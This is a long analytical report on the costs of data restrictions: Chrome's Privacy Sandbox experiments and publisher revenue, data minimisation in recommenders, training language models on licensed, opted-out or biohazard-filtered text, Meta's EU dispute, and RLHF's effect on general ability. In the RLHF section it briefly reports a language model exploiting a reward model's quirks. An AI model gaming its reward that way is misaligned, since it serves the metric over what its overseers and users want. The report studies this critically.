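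The low estimate comes from *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues*, a preliminary draft by Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019). They examined millions of ads sold by one large US media company in one week of May 2016 and concluded, as WARC reported, that a cookie added only about 4% to the publisher's revenue. The finding was politically useful because, according to MediaPost, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission had warned a year earlier that opting people out of online advertising by default would probably reduce the amount of free content on the web.

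The raw gap in their data was much larger than 4%. Johnson points out in *Economics of Digital Ad Identity* that ads with cookies earned $1.18 per thousand views and ads without them earned $0.74, a difference of 37%. Statistical adjustments reduced that to 11% in one model and 4% in another. Ravichandran and Korula object that some of the factors in such adjustments may depend on cookies. The factors in the 11% model include the advertiser's identity and the user's audience group.

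In a hypothetical example, a shoe shop will pay $3 per thousand views to reach people who have looked at its shoes. Without cookies, it can't recognise them, so an insurer buys the space for $1 and the publisher loses $2 per thousand views. An analysis that holds the advertiser constant misses this loss because it compares shoe ads only with shoe ads and insurance ads only with insurance ads.

Johnson also suggests that the company in the 4% study may have been a premium publisher whose pages attract advertisers regardless of who is reading. This is plausible because a few publishers in Google's experiment also lost very little. The 4% figure may be roughly right for that company, but it is a poor estimate for publishers in general.

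Google's 52% figure also has weaknesses. Advertisers could move their money to the many users who still had personalised ads, which would exaggerate the loss. Google switched off cookies only in its own systems, so other buyers may still have recognised some of the users, which would understate the loss. When the CMA reanalysed the data for UK users in 2020, it left out people whose browsers already blocked cookies and counted unsold ad space as zero revenue. It put the upper limit of the loss at 70%. A high figure also suited Google, which earned money from cookie-based advertising and was about to offer a replacement.

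### How the Chrome experiment worked

The CMA began investigating Google's plan in January 2021. Its main worry was that Google would take tracking away from rival advertising firms while keeping it for itself (CMA, 2025). In February 2022 the CMA accepted binding commitments that Google had offered, including one to measure how well the replacement worked, so the CMA did not need to use any legal power to order a test.

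The experiment covered three Privacy Sandbox tools:

- Protected Audience handles retargeting. The browser itself keeps a list of the interest groups its user belongs to, such as a department store's recent visitors, and runs the auction for ad space on the user's device.
- Topics gives advertisers a rough idea of a person's interests. Each week the browser picks five subjects from the sites the person visits and a sixth at random, out of 469 categories such as hockey or cats, and passes on up to three.
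- Attribution Reporting tells advertisers how many purchases or other valuable actions, known as conversions, followed from their ads. It adds random noise to the reports, and epsilon sets how much.

Google randomly assigned Chrome browsers to groups, as CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) sets out:

| Group | Share of Chrome traffic | Third-party cookies | Privacy Sandbox |
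|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 (status quo) | 1% | Yes | Not used for targeting |
| Control 2 | 0.25% | No | No |
| Treatment | 0.75% | No | Yes |
| Label-only | 7.5% | Present, but testers were to ignore them | Yes |

Comparing the first two groups shows the loss from removing cookies without replacing them, and comparing Control 1 with the treatment group shows the loss that remains with Privacy Sandbox. The label-only browsers gave testers a much larger sample, but companies outside the experiment could still read the cookies in them.

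The smaller groups were still large. Chrome removed cookies for 1% of its users in January 2024, or about 30 million people according to Johnson's *The Economics of PEAT*. Google checked that the groups were similar in characteristics such as the share of users in the UK and time spent browsing, and the CMA found no differences large enough to matter.

The CMA received 25 reports, one from Google and 24 from other businesses, of which 23 contained test results. Google paid grants to help other companies take part, on condition that they submitted their results to the CMA, so a company that took the money could not withhold a result it disliked. The grants did not depend on what a company did in its test, so the CMA saw little risk that they had distorted anyone's behaviour.

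### What publishers lost

Google tested first, between January and March 2024. Google (2024) reported that publishers' revenue from automated ad sales fell by 20% on Ad Manager and 18% on AdSense, a simpler Google service, when Privacy Sandbox replaced cookies. But Parsons, the chief product officer of Criteo, an advertising company that specialises in retargeting, wrote in *Privacy Sandbox Testing Results Show Shortfalls to Meet CMA Requirements* that publishers would lose an average of 60% of their revenue from Chrome.

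Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi at Boston University studied over 200 million ad views on sites managed by Raptive, which sells advertising for more than 5,000 publishers. They published the results in a 2025 working paper, *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* The final version, published in *PNAS* in 2026, reports larger losses than the working paper, and Boston University summarises them in *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* The same team had worked with an advertising buyer on a 2024 companion study, *Privacy-Enhanced versus Traditional Retargeting*.

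| Source | Outcome | Fall without cookies or a replacement | Fall with Privacy Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ad Manager | Publisher revenue | 34% | 20% |
| Google, AdSense | Publisher revenue | 21% | 18% |
| CMA, median of ten testers | Publisher revenue per ad shown | – | 30% |
| Parsons, for Criteo | Publisher revenue, as Criteo describes it | – | 60% |
| Gu and colleagues, working paper | Publisher revenue | 29.1% | about 28% |
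| Boston University, *PNAS* version | Publisher revenue | 35% | about 34% |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Clicks on retargeting ads | 88.3% | 47.4% |

Privacy Sandbox recovered 4.2% of the loss according to the working paper, and about 4% according to the final version. The two "about" figures are calculated from these shares.

Google's 20% fall in revenue partly reflects an increase in the number of ads shown. The CMA reports that revenue per ad on Ad Manager fell by 27%, close to the 30% that other testers typically found. But Ad Manager also showed about 8% more ads in the treatment group, so total revenue fell by only about 21% (0.73 × 1.08 ≈ 0.79). The CMA thought this pattern was consistent with business moving from Google's rivals to Google, because few rivals were ready to use Privacy Sandbox at the time, but it gave this evidence little weight on its own. If business did move to Google,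 publishers that also sell ads through other companies lost more than 20%.

Google presented its 2024 results as "significant progress" since the 52% loss in its 2019 experiment. However, the 2024 loss on Ad Manager was only 34% even without Privacy Sandbox, so more than half of the apparent improvement did not come from Privacy Sandbox. The 2019 experiment had switched off all personalised ads, whereas in 2024 publishers could still use their own data about their readers. The two experiments also covered different sets of publishers.

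Criteo's 60% figure is a weak basis for a claim about publishers' whole income. The company calculated it from its own advertisers' spending, which it adjusted according to how well their campaigns performed. Retargeting depends on cookies more than most advertising does, and Google found that spending on retargeting campaigns fell by 47–51% on one of its buying platforms. The 60% may well be a fair measure of what Criteo would have stopped paying publishers, but publishers would have recovered some of that money by selling the same space to other advertisers at a lower price.

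Criteo had reasons to stress the damage, since its business was at risk and it was using the same post to ask Google for more data and a slower rollout. Parsons says Google had promised to limit publishers' losses to 5%. Even in Google's own results, losses far exceeded that limit.

### Why the Boston University figures differ

Privacy Sandbox at first looked more useful in the Raptive data. In Johnson's slides, average ad prices were 28% lower without cookies and 25% lower with Privacy Sandbox, so the tools seemed to recover about 11% of the loss. But running an auction inside the browser takes time, and some ads never loaded and so earned nothing. The treatment group showed 3.1% fewer ads than the researchers expected based on the other groups.

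The correction is simple. If revenue per ad with cookies is 100, it was 71.76 without them and 74.86 with Privacy Sandbox. Counting the missing ads as zero reduces the last figure to 74.86 × 0.969 = 72.54. The recovered share is then

(72.54 − 71.76) / (100 − 71.76) = 2.8%.

A company that reported only the price of the ads that loaded would have made its replacement look about four times as effective.

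The change from 29.1% in the working paper to 35% in *PNAS* probably comes from the analysis, such as which users count or how much weight each publisher gets, because both versions use the same experiment and about the same number of ad views. Boston University's account does not give a reason. Missing ads can't explain the change, because they affect the Privacy Sandbox group and both figures describe the loss without Privacy Sandbox. The CMA's reanalysis of the 2019 data moved an estimate from 52% to as much as 70%, so analysis choices can easily make a difference of six points. It is safer to treat the loss for Raptive's publishers as roughly 30–35% than to rely on either exact number.

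The loss also varies widely by region. The *PNAS* study estimates it at about 66% in the European Union, nearly twice the overall average. A European publisher could therefore have been right to warn that it would lose most of its revenue from these users, but the same warning would have been wrong for most publishers elsewhere.

The companion study found a much higher recovery. Clicks on retargeting ads fell by 88.3% without cookies and by 47.4% when Privacy Sandbox replaced them, so Privacy Sandbox recovered 46.3% of the lost clicks. It also recovered 43.5% of the lost conversions that followed a click.

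The results differ partly because Kobayashi and colleagues studied advertisers whose buying platform had adopted Privacy Sandbox, while the Raptive data covered every buyer, including the many that had not. Johnson told AdExchanger that if nobody uses Privacy Sandbox, "the effect will be zero relative to the cookieless baseline."

Auctions probably widened the gap. A retargeting firm that can recognise people again regains nearly the full value of each ad it wins. The publisher would otherwise have sold the space to another bidder, so it gains only the difference between the two bids. A tool can therefore restore half of an advertiser's clicks while adding very little to a publisher's income.

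Advertisers as a whole lost much less than the click figures suggest, because most purchases at an online shop do not come from retargeting. Total conversions fell by about 4.4% when cookies were removed and 3.6% when Privacy Sandbox replaced them, although these estimates are imprecise. Each dollar spent through Privacy Sandbox bought 86% as many clicks as before. Kobayashi and colleagues think this was mainly because too few publishers and sellers offered ad space through it.

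The CMA found that ad measurement also worsened, typically by 20–50% for testers of Attribution Reporting. Campaigns that produced many conversions were less affected. Testers generally argued that only the highest available epsilon, which adds the least noise, would be acceptable.

Nearly everyone who produced these numbers had an interest in cookies or their replacement. Raptive earns its income from advertising, and its strategy chief publicly backed Criteo's demands. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation, a US non-profit, funded the publisher study, and the NET Institute supported the companion study. Johnson worked on both and on the earlier 52% estimate, so the three results are not fully independent. Random assignment by Chrome limits how far any of these parties could have tilted the results, and Google's figure of 34% without cookies is close to Boston University's 35%. Google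 had a reason to make Privacy Sandbox look good, but once it planned to remove cookies, it had no reason to exaggerate the cost of removing them.

### Biases in the experiment

The experiment randomised browsers but not the companies that bid for ads in them. The CMA examined how this and other problems affected the results. Some of the problems made the loss look too large, and others made it look too small.

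**Uneven participation.** Advertising firms could bid for users with cookies through their existing systems, but had to invest in new software to use Privacy Sandbox. Fewer bidders and sellers took part in the treatment group, which probably lowered publishers' revenue there and exaggerated the loss. The problem was worst in Google's test, because most other companies had not yet started. Companies and advertisers that were particularly worried about losing cookies may also have been more eager to take part, which would exaggerate the loss further.

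Some companies that sell ad space failed to pass on the labels showing which test group a browser belonged to. More labels went missing from the control group, which made the treatment group look better. Criteo estimated that this could inflate the treatment group's revenue, relative to the control group's, by about 50%, so that a 60% loss would look like a 40% loss. Criteo found ways to correct for this, as did Kobayashi and colleagues. Many testers' figures also excluded ads that loaded too slowly to appear, which hid part of the loss.

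Cookie signals leaked between the test groups, and most leaks made the loss look smaller. The bidding software had been trained on years of cookie data, and testers could not retrain it on so few users. Some sellers also recognised people by other means and passed the information on as though it came from a cookie, a practice called ID bridging. In the label-only group, the loss looked larger because testers who ignored the cookies were bidding against outsiders who could still use them. The CMA therefore gave more weight to tests in which Chrome had actually removed the cookies.

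As in Google's 2019 experiment, advertisers could move money to users who still had cookies, which may have exaggerated the loss. Some testers prevented this by spending the same amount on users with and without cookies, but that artificially narrowed the difference in publishers' revenue. It also hid a shift that would happen in reality, from ordinary websites to Google's own services. In Google's tests, the estimated revenue loss was 0–10% for its search ads and 10–20% for YouTube, so search in particular might have attracted money that other publishers lost.

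Google was still developing Privacy Sandbox during the tests and improved it afterwards, so the measured loss was probably larger than later versions would have caused. But Google's headline results excluded traffic that the tools could not yet handle, and several of its figures were worse with that traffic included. The CMA also thought the delays in Protected Audience might get worse at a larger scale unless companies invested more in it.

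A test lasting several months tends to overstate the lasting loss, because few publishers will rebuild their business in that time around ads that match a page's content or data from their own registered readers. One publisher that used alternative ways of identifying people reduced its loss by a median of nine percentage points across the regions it tested. However, an identifier that replaces the cookie can also restore some of the tracking that removing cookies was supposed to end.

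No one has calculated the net effect of these biases, and the CMA could not tell the direction of all of them. It treated the results as a snapshot of early 2024 and noted several reasons why real outcomes might have been better. So 30% is a reasonable estimate of the immediate loss per ad if Google had removed cookies with the tools as they were then. It is probably too high as a forecast for several years later, unless advertisers had moved a large part of their budgets to search and social media.

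### Google's decision to keep cookies

On 22 July 2024, the day it published its test results, Google announced that it no longer planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome. Instead, it would show all users a prompt asking whether to keep them. Google dropped the prompt on 22 April 2025, leaving users with the existing choices in Chrome's settings. The Boston University researchers write in *PNAS* that their findings and other studies "informed Google's decision to abandon its plan".

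Google then asked the CMA to release it from its commitments. All fifteen organisations that responded to the CMA's consultation opposed this, partly because Google might change its mind again. The CMA decided that its concerns had depended on Google removing cookies, which Google no longer planned to do, and released Google from the commitments on 17 October 2025. Google announced the same day that it would retire most of the Privacy Sandbox tools, including the three in the experiment. Few companies depended on them by then. Fewer than 20% of the websites in Johnson's adoption data ran Protected Audience auctions.

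Because Chrome kept third-party cookies, nobody can check these forecasts against the effects of a full removal, as they can for Apple's tracking prompt on iPhones. Google scheduled the last of the retired tools for removal from Chrome in July 2026. That month, *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026) reported that 75% of websites still used conventional third-party cookies.

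## Training on less data: recommendation systems and language models

Removing third-party cookies would have limited tracking across websites, but privacy law also restricts what a company may collect about its own users. In the EU, Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out the principle of data minimisation, which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the company's stated purpose.

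For many purposes, it is easy to tell which data is necessary. A shop needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel, but not their blood type. The limit is less clear for a service that recommends films, because one more rating from a user might always improve its recommendations a little. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) notes that "improving user experience" is generally too vague to count as a purpose under the GDPR, and proposes tying the purpose to a measurable level of performance. A company would plot the quality of its recommendations against the amount of data it holds per user, and could call more data necessary only while it still improved the recommendations.

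The legal question is then how much performance the law expects a company to give up, compared with using its full dataset, and the curve doesn't show that. The word "adequate" can also be a reason to collect more data, because a system may have too little about a minority group to serve its members accurately.

### Recommendations from fewer ratings

Biega and colleagues tested the idea on about 2,500 people who had each rated at least 45 films in MovieLens, a public dataset of ratings from half a star to five stars. They kept all the data from 70% of the users and gave the system only a limited number of ratings from each of the others. They then checked its predictions against ratings they had held back.

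The researchers compared two standard methods. The nearest-neighbour method finds up to 30 people with similar tastes who have rated a film and averages their ratings, giving more weight to the most similar people. Matrix factorisation learns 30 numbers for each user and each film, and predicts a rating partly from how well the two sets match. The table shows the typical error in stars (the root-mean-square error) when the researchers chose at random which ratings to keep.

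| Ratings kept per user | Data withheld | Error, nearest neighbours | Error, matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0.915 | 0.818 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.051 | 0.861 |
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |

With 15 ratings per user, the error rose by 5% for nearest neighbours and by 1% for matrix factorisation. Matrix factorisation with a single rating per user made smaller errors than nearest neighbours did with all the ratings. A company using nearest neighbours could therefore truthfully report that its product gets worse without long user histories, even though switching to matrix factorisation would more than make up for the loss.

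The small losses call for some caution. About 61% of the ratings were 3, 3.5 or 4 stars, so a system that knows almost nothing about someone can come close by guessing 3.5. Matrix factorisation ranked films about as well with one rating per user as with all of them, so its rankings may have depended mostly on which films people like in general. When the researchers removed the parts of the method that record average ratings, withholding data caused larger losses. Either these users' histories contributed little, which would give the company a weak case for keeping them, or the test was not sensitive enough to detect good personalisation.

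The system could also learn from the full histories of the other 70% of users. The result therefore applies to an established company that holds less data about some of its users, but does not show that anyone could have built the system from 15 ratings per person.

The averages hid large differences between individuals. Biega and colleagues distinguish two possible standards, where λ is the largest loss allowed:

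- Global minimisation requires the average loss across all users to be at most λ.
- Per-user minimisation requires the loss to be at most λ for every single user.

With less data, the overall spread of errors barely changed, but some people got much worse predictions, so a company could discard much less data under the per-user standard. People whose predictions had been most accurate tended to lose the most accuracy. Biega and colleagues describe them as underserved, although their low errors mean the system had served them well. Part of the pattern may be luck, since someone whose predictions were unusually good by chance will probably do worse after any change. With nearest neighbours, traits such as the number of ratings and the variety of genres explained at most about 10% of the differences in lost accuracy, so a company could not easily tell in advance who needs a longer history. *What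 Data is Really Necessary?* (2025) argues that the necessary amount depends on the user, and that the same limit for everyone may therefore fit the legal principle badly.

### A rule for when to stop collecting

Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, turn the performance curve into a stopping rule called FIDO. The company collects ratings in batches and takes three steps after each one:

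1. It trains the system on samples of different sizes from the data it already has, and measures the error each time.
2. It fits a curve to those errors.
3. It stops collecting if the curve shows that another rating would reduce the error by less than a chosen threshold.

The curve has the form error = a × n^(−b), where n is the number of ratings. The gain from one more rating is therefore b × error / n. But b changes as n grows. Errors typically fall slowly while there is very little data, then steadily, then hardly at all, so FIDO fits a separate curve to each phase.

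Suppose a company has 200,000 ratings and a mean squared error of 0.48. It will stop collecting ratings when another 100,000, at the current rate of improvement, would reduce the error by less than 0.02, or 2 × 10^−7 per rating. In the steady phase b was 0.25, so each new rating would reduce the error by about 0.25 × 0.48 / 200,000 = 6 × 10^−7, three times the threshold. If the company assumes b will stay the same, it will continue until it has about 480,000 ratings. But if the latest batches show that b has dropped to 0.05, each new rating would reduce the error by only 1.2 × 10^−7, and the company should stop now.

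The same thing happened when Shanmugam and colleagues applied this threshold to real data, using ratings of local businesses by 1,500 Google users in batches of 2% of the available ratings. A calculation using all the data put the correct stopping point at 42% of it. FIDO stopped at 41% on average, while the usual single curve stopped at 62%. A company that forecasts with the usual curve may therefore overstate, in good faith, how much data it needs.

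The correct stopping point depends heavily on the threshold, which someone still has to choose. The researchers also tried two algorithms that pick which ratings to request. Halving the threshold moved the correct stopping point from 42% of the data to 75% with one algorithm, and from 36% to 96% with the other. One of these algorithms also took a large share of its data from a few users, which would sit oddly with the purpose of a privacy rule. For roughly 20% of users, more data made the predictions worse.

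Shanmugam and colleagues describe a method by Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2021) that an outside auditor can use to test which kinds of data an existing model needs. The auditor replaces a piece of information, such as a customer's age, with an estimate and checks whether the predictions stay accurate enough. If they do, the model does not need the real value. The audit does not examine the choice of model, so it would not catch a company that deliberately chose one that depends on a lot of personal data, a tactic Shanmugam and colleagues warn about.

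Holding less data does not guarantee privacy, either. Biega and colleagues treat minimisation as part of data protection rather than as a definition of privacy. Someone who knows a few of the films a person has rated may be able to find that person's profile in an anonymous dataset and see their other ratings. In tests by Biega and colleagues, profiles reduced to a person's favourite or least favourite films were easier to single out than profiles reduced to films that many people had rated. Even if a company keeps only one record about a person, that record may be the most sensitive one. Differential privacy addresses a different risk, leakage from the trained model.

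### OpenAI's warning and openly licensed text

Language models need far more data than recommendation systems, and much of it is text that developers copied from the web. In 2023 a UK House of Lords committee asked about options for building such models without copyrighted data. OpenAI's *written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024), dated 5 December 2023, said it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials" because copyright now covers virtually every sort of human expression. It said a model limited to public-domain books and drawings from more than a century ago might be "an interesting experiment" but would not meet people's needs.

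That answer left out the options between century-old books and the whole web. Developers can pay for text, and OpenAI listed licensed data among its three main sources and mentioned a deal with the Associated Press. They can also use openly licensed text, whose owners let anyone copy, change and share it. Most of this text is still under copyright, so a model trained on it would not contradict OpenAI's sentence as written. But it would test the stronger claim many readers might take from that sentence, that useful models require text whose owners have not given permission.

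Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They gathered eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, government documents, old books and online forums. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The table compares them with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, trained on the same numbers of tokens, and with Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model trained on 36 trillion. The average in the last row excludes the two programming tests.

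| Test | Comma, 1T tokens | Llama 1 | Comma, 2T tokens | Llama 2 | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 42.4 | 34.8 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 77.0 |
| HellaSwag (how a text continues) | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 70.8 | 77.2 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.5 | 19.9 | 44.2 | 26.1 | 94.5 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 54.7 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 55.8 | 71.3 |
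| Average of 9 tests | 58.9 | 59.9 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 69.1 |

Both Comma models beat the matching Llama on average, but only because they score higher on programming, where much good text is openly licensed. On the other nine tests they trail by 1.0 and 1.5 points. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of other differences between the developers' methods.

A smaller experiment by Kandpal and colleagues isolates the effect of the data much better. They trained otherwise identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on the Comma data averaged 40.8 on seven tests, and the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web text, averaged 43.7. The 2.9-point gap came mostly from common-sense questions. The two models differed by 8.3 points on HellaSwag but scored almost the same on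 school science and MMLU. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that their collection has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports.

The amount of open text is a bigger obstacle for frontier models. After cleaning, the collection shrank to 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens. The team repeated many sources six times to reach one trillion tokens and up to 16 times to reach two trillion, and they think this repetition probably hurt the results of the larger run. Matching Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would require repeating the whole collection almost 80 times. About half of the raw collection dates from 2020 or later, so the supply is growing, but too slowly to close that gap soon.

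Comma therefore shows that "impossible" was wrong for a small model that is useful by the standards of 2023, when OpenAI made its statement. It does not refute the claim about "today's leading AI models", which even then meant systems such as GPT-4 that were much stronger than either Llama. Qwen3's large lead does not prove OpenAI right either, because Qwen3 had 18 to 36 times as much training as the Comma models. Only a far larger run on open or paid-for text could settle whether OpenAI's claim is true.

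### Website opt-outs and hazardous biology

Most proposed restrictions would remove much less text than Comma's did. Website owners can ask AI companies not to copy their pages by listing the companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) in a file called robots.txt. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a developer loses by respecting those requests. They removed every site that was blocking any of the main AI crawlers in January 2025 from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, which cut the text by 8%. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full collection and the other from the reduced one.

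The model trained without the opted-out text averaged 42.8 on ten tests, and the model trained with it averaged 42.5. The advantage comes from one test, Winogrande, and without that test the first model is 0.3 points behind. Either way, the difference is negligible. Removing the text of a further 1,158 news publishers, about 4% of the total, gave an average of 42.6.

Part of the explanation is that the opt-outs protected less text than they appeared to. Pages that reproduced a passage from *The New York Times* made up 0.354% of the full collection and 0.267% of the reduced one, because other sites had republished the articles. A developer that honored the opt-outs would therefore still have some of the newspaper's text. The restriction did make the model reproduce slightly less of that text and answer slightly fewer questions about the newspaper's articles.

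Medicine was the exception. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens, excluding sites that had opted out, and then trained it on another 100 billion tokens either with or without the blocked medical sites. Including those sites raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. There is therefore some support for the warning that opt-outs would hurt a medical chatbot, but very little evidence that they would hurt a general one.

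The experiment probably understates the full effect of opt-outs. FineWeb-Edu comes from Common Crawl, a public web archive whose crawler already obeys robots.txt, so both versions lacked sites that had blocked the crawler from the start. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found signs of this in Slovakia, where 2.94% of sites on a list taken from Common Crawl had opted out of AI training, compared with 4.78% of sites not on the list. The models were also too small for some of the tests. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, both scored about 20%, the score expected from guessing. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap would grow with larger models.

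In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data so that they could release models for anyone to download without teaching them facts that might help someone build a biological weapon. Their stricter filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words such as "pathogen". It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A second version used a small AI model to check the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it judged harmless. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

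The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training needed. At the rate AI has been getting cheaper, that amounts to a delay of about a day. The protection withstood up to 300 million tokens of additional training on the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could. The models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool.

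This finding covers only capabilities unrelated to the filtered text. The researchers deliberately filtered too much, and a list of terms that includes "pathogen" will catch many ordinary medical papers. General tests would not detect the loss of knowledge that a virologist needs. The result is good evidence against the claim that filtering hazardous text ruins a general-purpose model, but it doesn't show that the model remains as useful to biologists.

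Both experiments also kept the amount of training constant, so removing 8% of the available text did not reduce how much text the models were trained on. A leading developer that already uses all the good text it can find would have to repeat some of the remaining text or train on less.

### Meta's warning about Europeans' posts

Copyright and privacy rules restrict different texts. A privacy rule might restrict an openly licensed forum post that names a real person, but not a copyrighted novel that contains no personal data. Kandpal and colleagues masked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in much of their text, but they selected it mainly by licence. The language model experiments therefore provide evidence about restricting data in general, but little about the effects of a privacy law.

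Meta's warning did concern a privacy law. In 2024 it planned to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU, who could object by filling in a form. The privacy group NOYB complained to 11 national regulators, ABC News reported in *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. On 10 June, Meta's *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024) argued that without such posts its models "won't accurately understand important regional languages, cultures or trending topics on social media", and that Europeans would be "ill-served". Ireland's Data Protection Commission then asked Meta to delay the training. On 14 June Meta added that without local information it could offer only "a second-rate experience", and so could not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the time being.

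Nine months later Meta launched the assistant in 41 European countries anyway. A company spokesperson, quoted in Maginative's *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities*, said the model "wasn't trained on first-party data from users in the EU". In April 2025 Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) called the launch "successful" and announced that Meta would now train on Europeans' public posts so that its AI could better reflect their cultures, languages and history. Fortune's *European users’ public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025) reported that the training was due to start on 27 May for everyone who had not opted out.

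The launch disproves the claim that Meta could not offer the assistant without the posts, but it does not show whether the assistant was second-rate. "Successful" may refer to the number of users, and Meta's announcement gave no measurements. The Decoder's *Meta launches AI assistant in EU with limited features* reported that the European version also had fewer features than the American one, so comparing user satisfaction on the two continents would not isolate the effect of the missing data.

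The experiments above give mixed evidence on this question. News was easy to replace because other sites repeat it, but few sites republish Facebook comments in Slovak dialect. Comma's weak results on everyday common sense also suggest that informal writing by ordinary people is hard to replace with official and academic text. But Europeans also write a great deal outside Meta's platforms, and Meta's model could learn from that.

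Meta could test its warning by training two otherwise identical models, one with the European posts and one without, and asking speakers of each language to compare the answers blind. The results might well differ between German, which is common on the open web, and Maltese, which is much less common there.

The clearest measured effect of the regulator's intervention is the delay. Meta began notifying Europeans of its plans in May 2024 but started the training about a year later than it had intended, using the posts of adults who did not object. In its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the Data Protection Commission says its talks with AI companies led to additional safeguards before their European launches.

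## Preference training and general ability: from InstructGPT to current models

Preference training changes how a language model uses what it has already learned from its training text. A raw model only continues text. When OpenAI's researchers asked the raw GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced more story assignments. InstructGPT, the version trained on people's preferences, wrote the story, but the same training made it worse at several standard tests.

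### How RLHF works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT's training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The method, RLHF, has three steps:

1. **Demonstrations.** The model learns to imitate good answers that people wrote, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Reward model.** For 33,000 prompts, paid labellers rank between four and nine answers. A second model learns to give each answer a score that predicts these rankings.
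3. **Optimisation.** The language model answers 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning makes answers with high scores more likely.

The reward model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

Pr[a labeller prefers A to B] = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. The optimisation step then maximises the average of

score − β × ln(p_new / p_start),

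where p_new is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and p_start is the probability after the first step. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets its size.

Preference training can reduce a model's other abilities in several ways, including forgetting, which happens because training changes parameters that other tasks also use. About 57% of InstructGPT's prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming and over 96% were in English, so the model was trained on little translation while its parameters changed.

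The reward can also capture too little of what people want. InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted only 69.6% of the choices made by labellers it had not learned from. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic fitted two reward models to separate halves of their data and optimised a language model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, that reward model gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the language model was exploiting the first one's quirks. In a simulation of repeated RLHF, *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) found that a very small reward model left the system far from the best result for users, and that larger ones could do substantially better.

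The optimisation can also make answers less varied and the model's probabilities less reliable. If it ran to completion, it would multiply the odds between two answers by e^(score difference / β). OpenAI's default β was 0.02. By this report's own calculation, if answer A scored 0.14 higher than answer B, labellers would prefer A only about 53% of the time, but the odds in favour of A would grow by a factor of e^7, or about 1,100, and B would almost disappear. Real training stops well before that point, but it pushes in that direction.

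### The first measurements

There was already general concern that alignment might act as a tax on performance when *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* tested the idea in 2021, using a prompt containing 14 example conversations rather than RLHF. Besides the programming results described earlier, it found that the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size on Lambada, a test of guessing a passage's last word. Changing the format of the questions affected those scores much more than the prompt did.

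The first detailed figures for RLHF came from InstructGPT. The table shows results for the largest version, which has 175 billion parameters. Each prompt included a few solved examples, except in the last row.

| Test | GPT-3 | After demonstrations | After RLHF | RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
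| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (how a text continues) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether one statement follows from another) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| DROP, no solved examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

The last column shows the results of OpenAI's remedy, which was to keep training the model on text from its original training during the optimisation step. This recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the loss on DROP and translation. It doubled the training time in a smaller experiment, but the largest model's RLHF run still used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. In tests on a smaller model, strengthening the drift penalty instead did not restore the scores, even with β at 100 times its default. That makes sense if the problem is forgetting, since a penalty measured on customers'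 prompts does little to protect translation.

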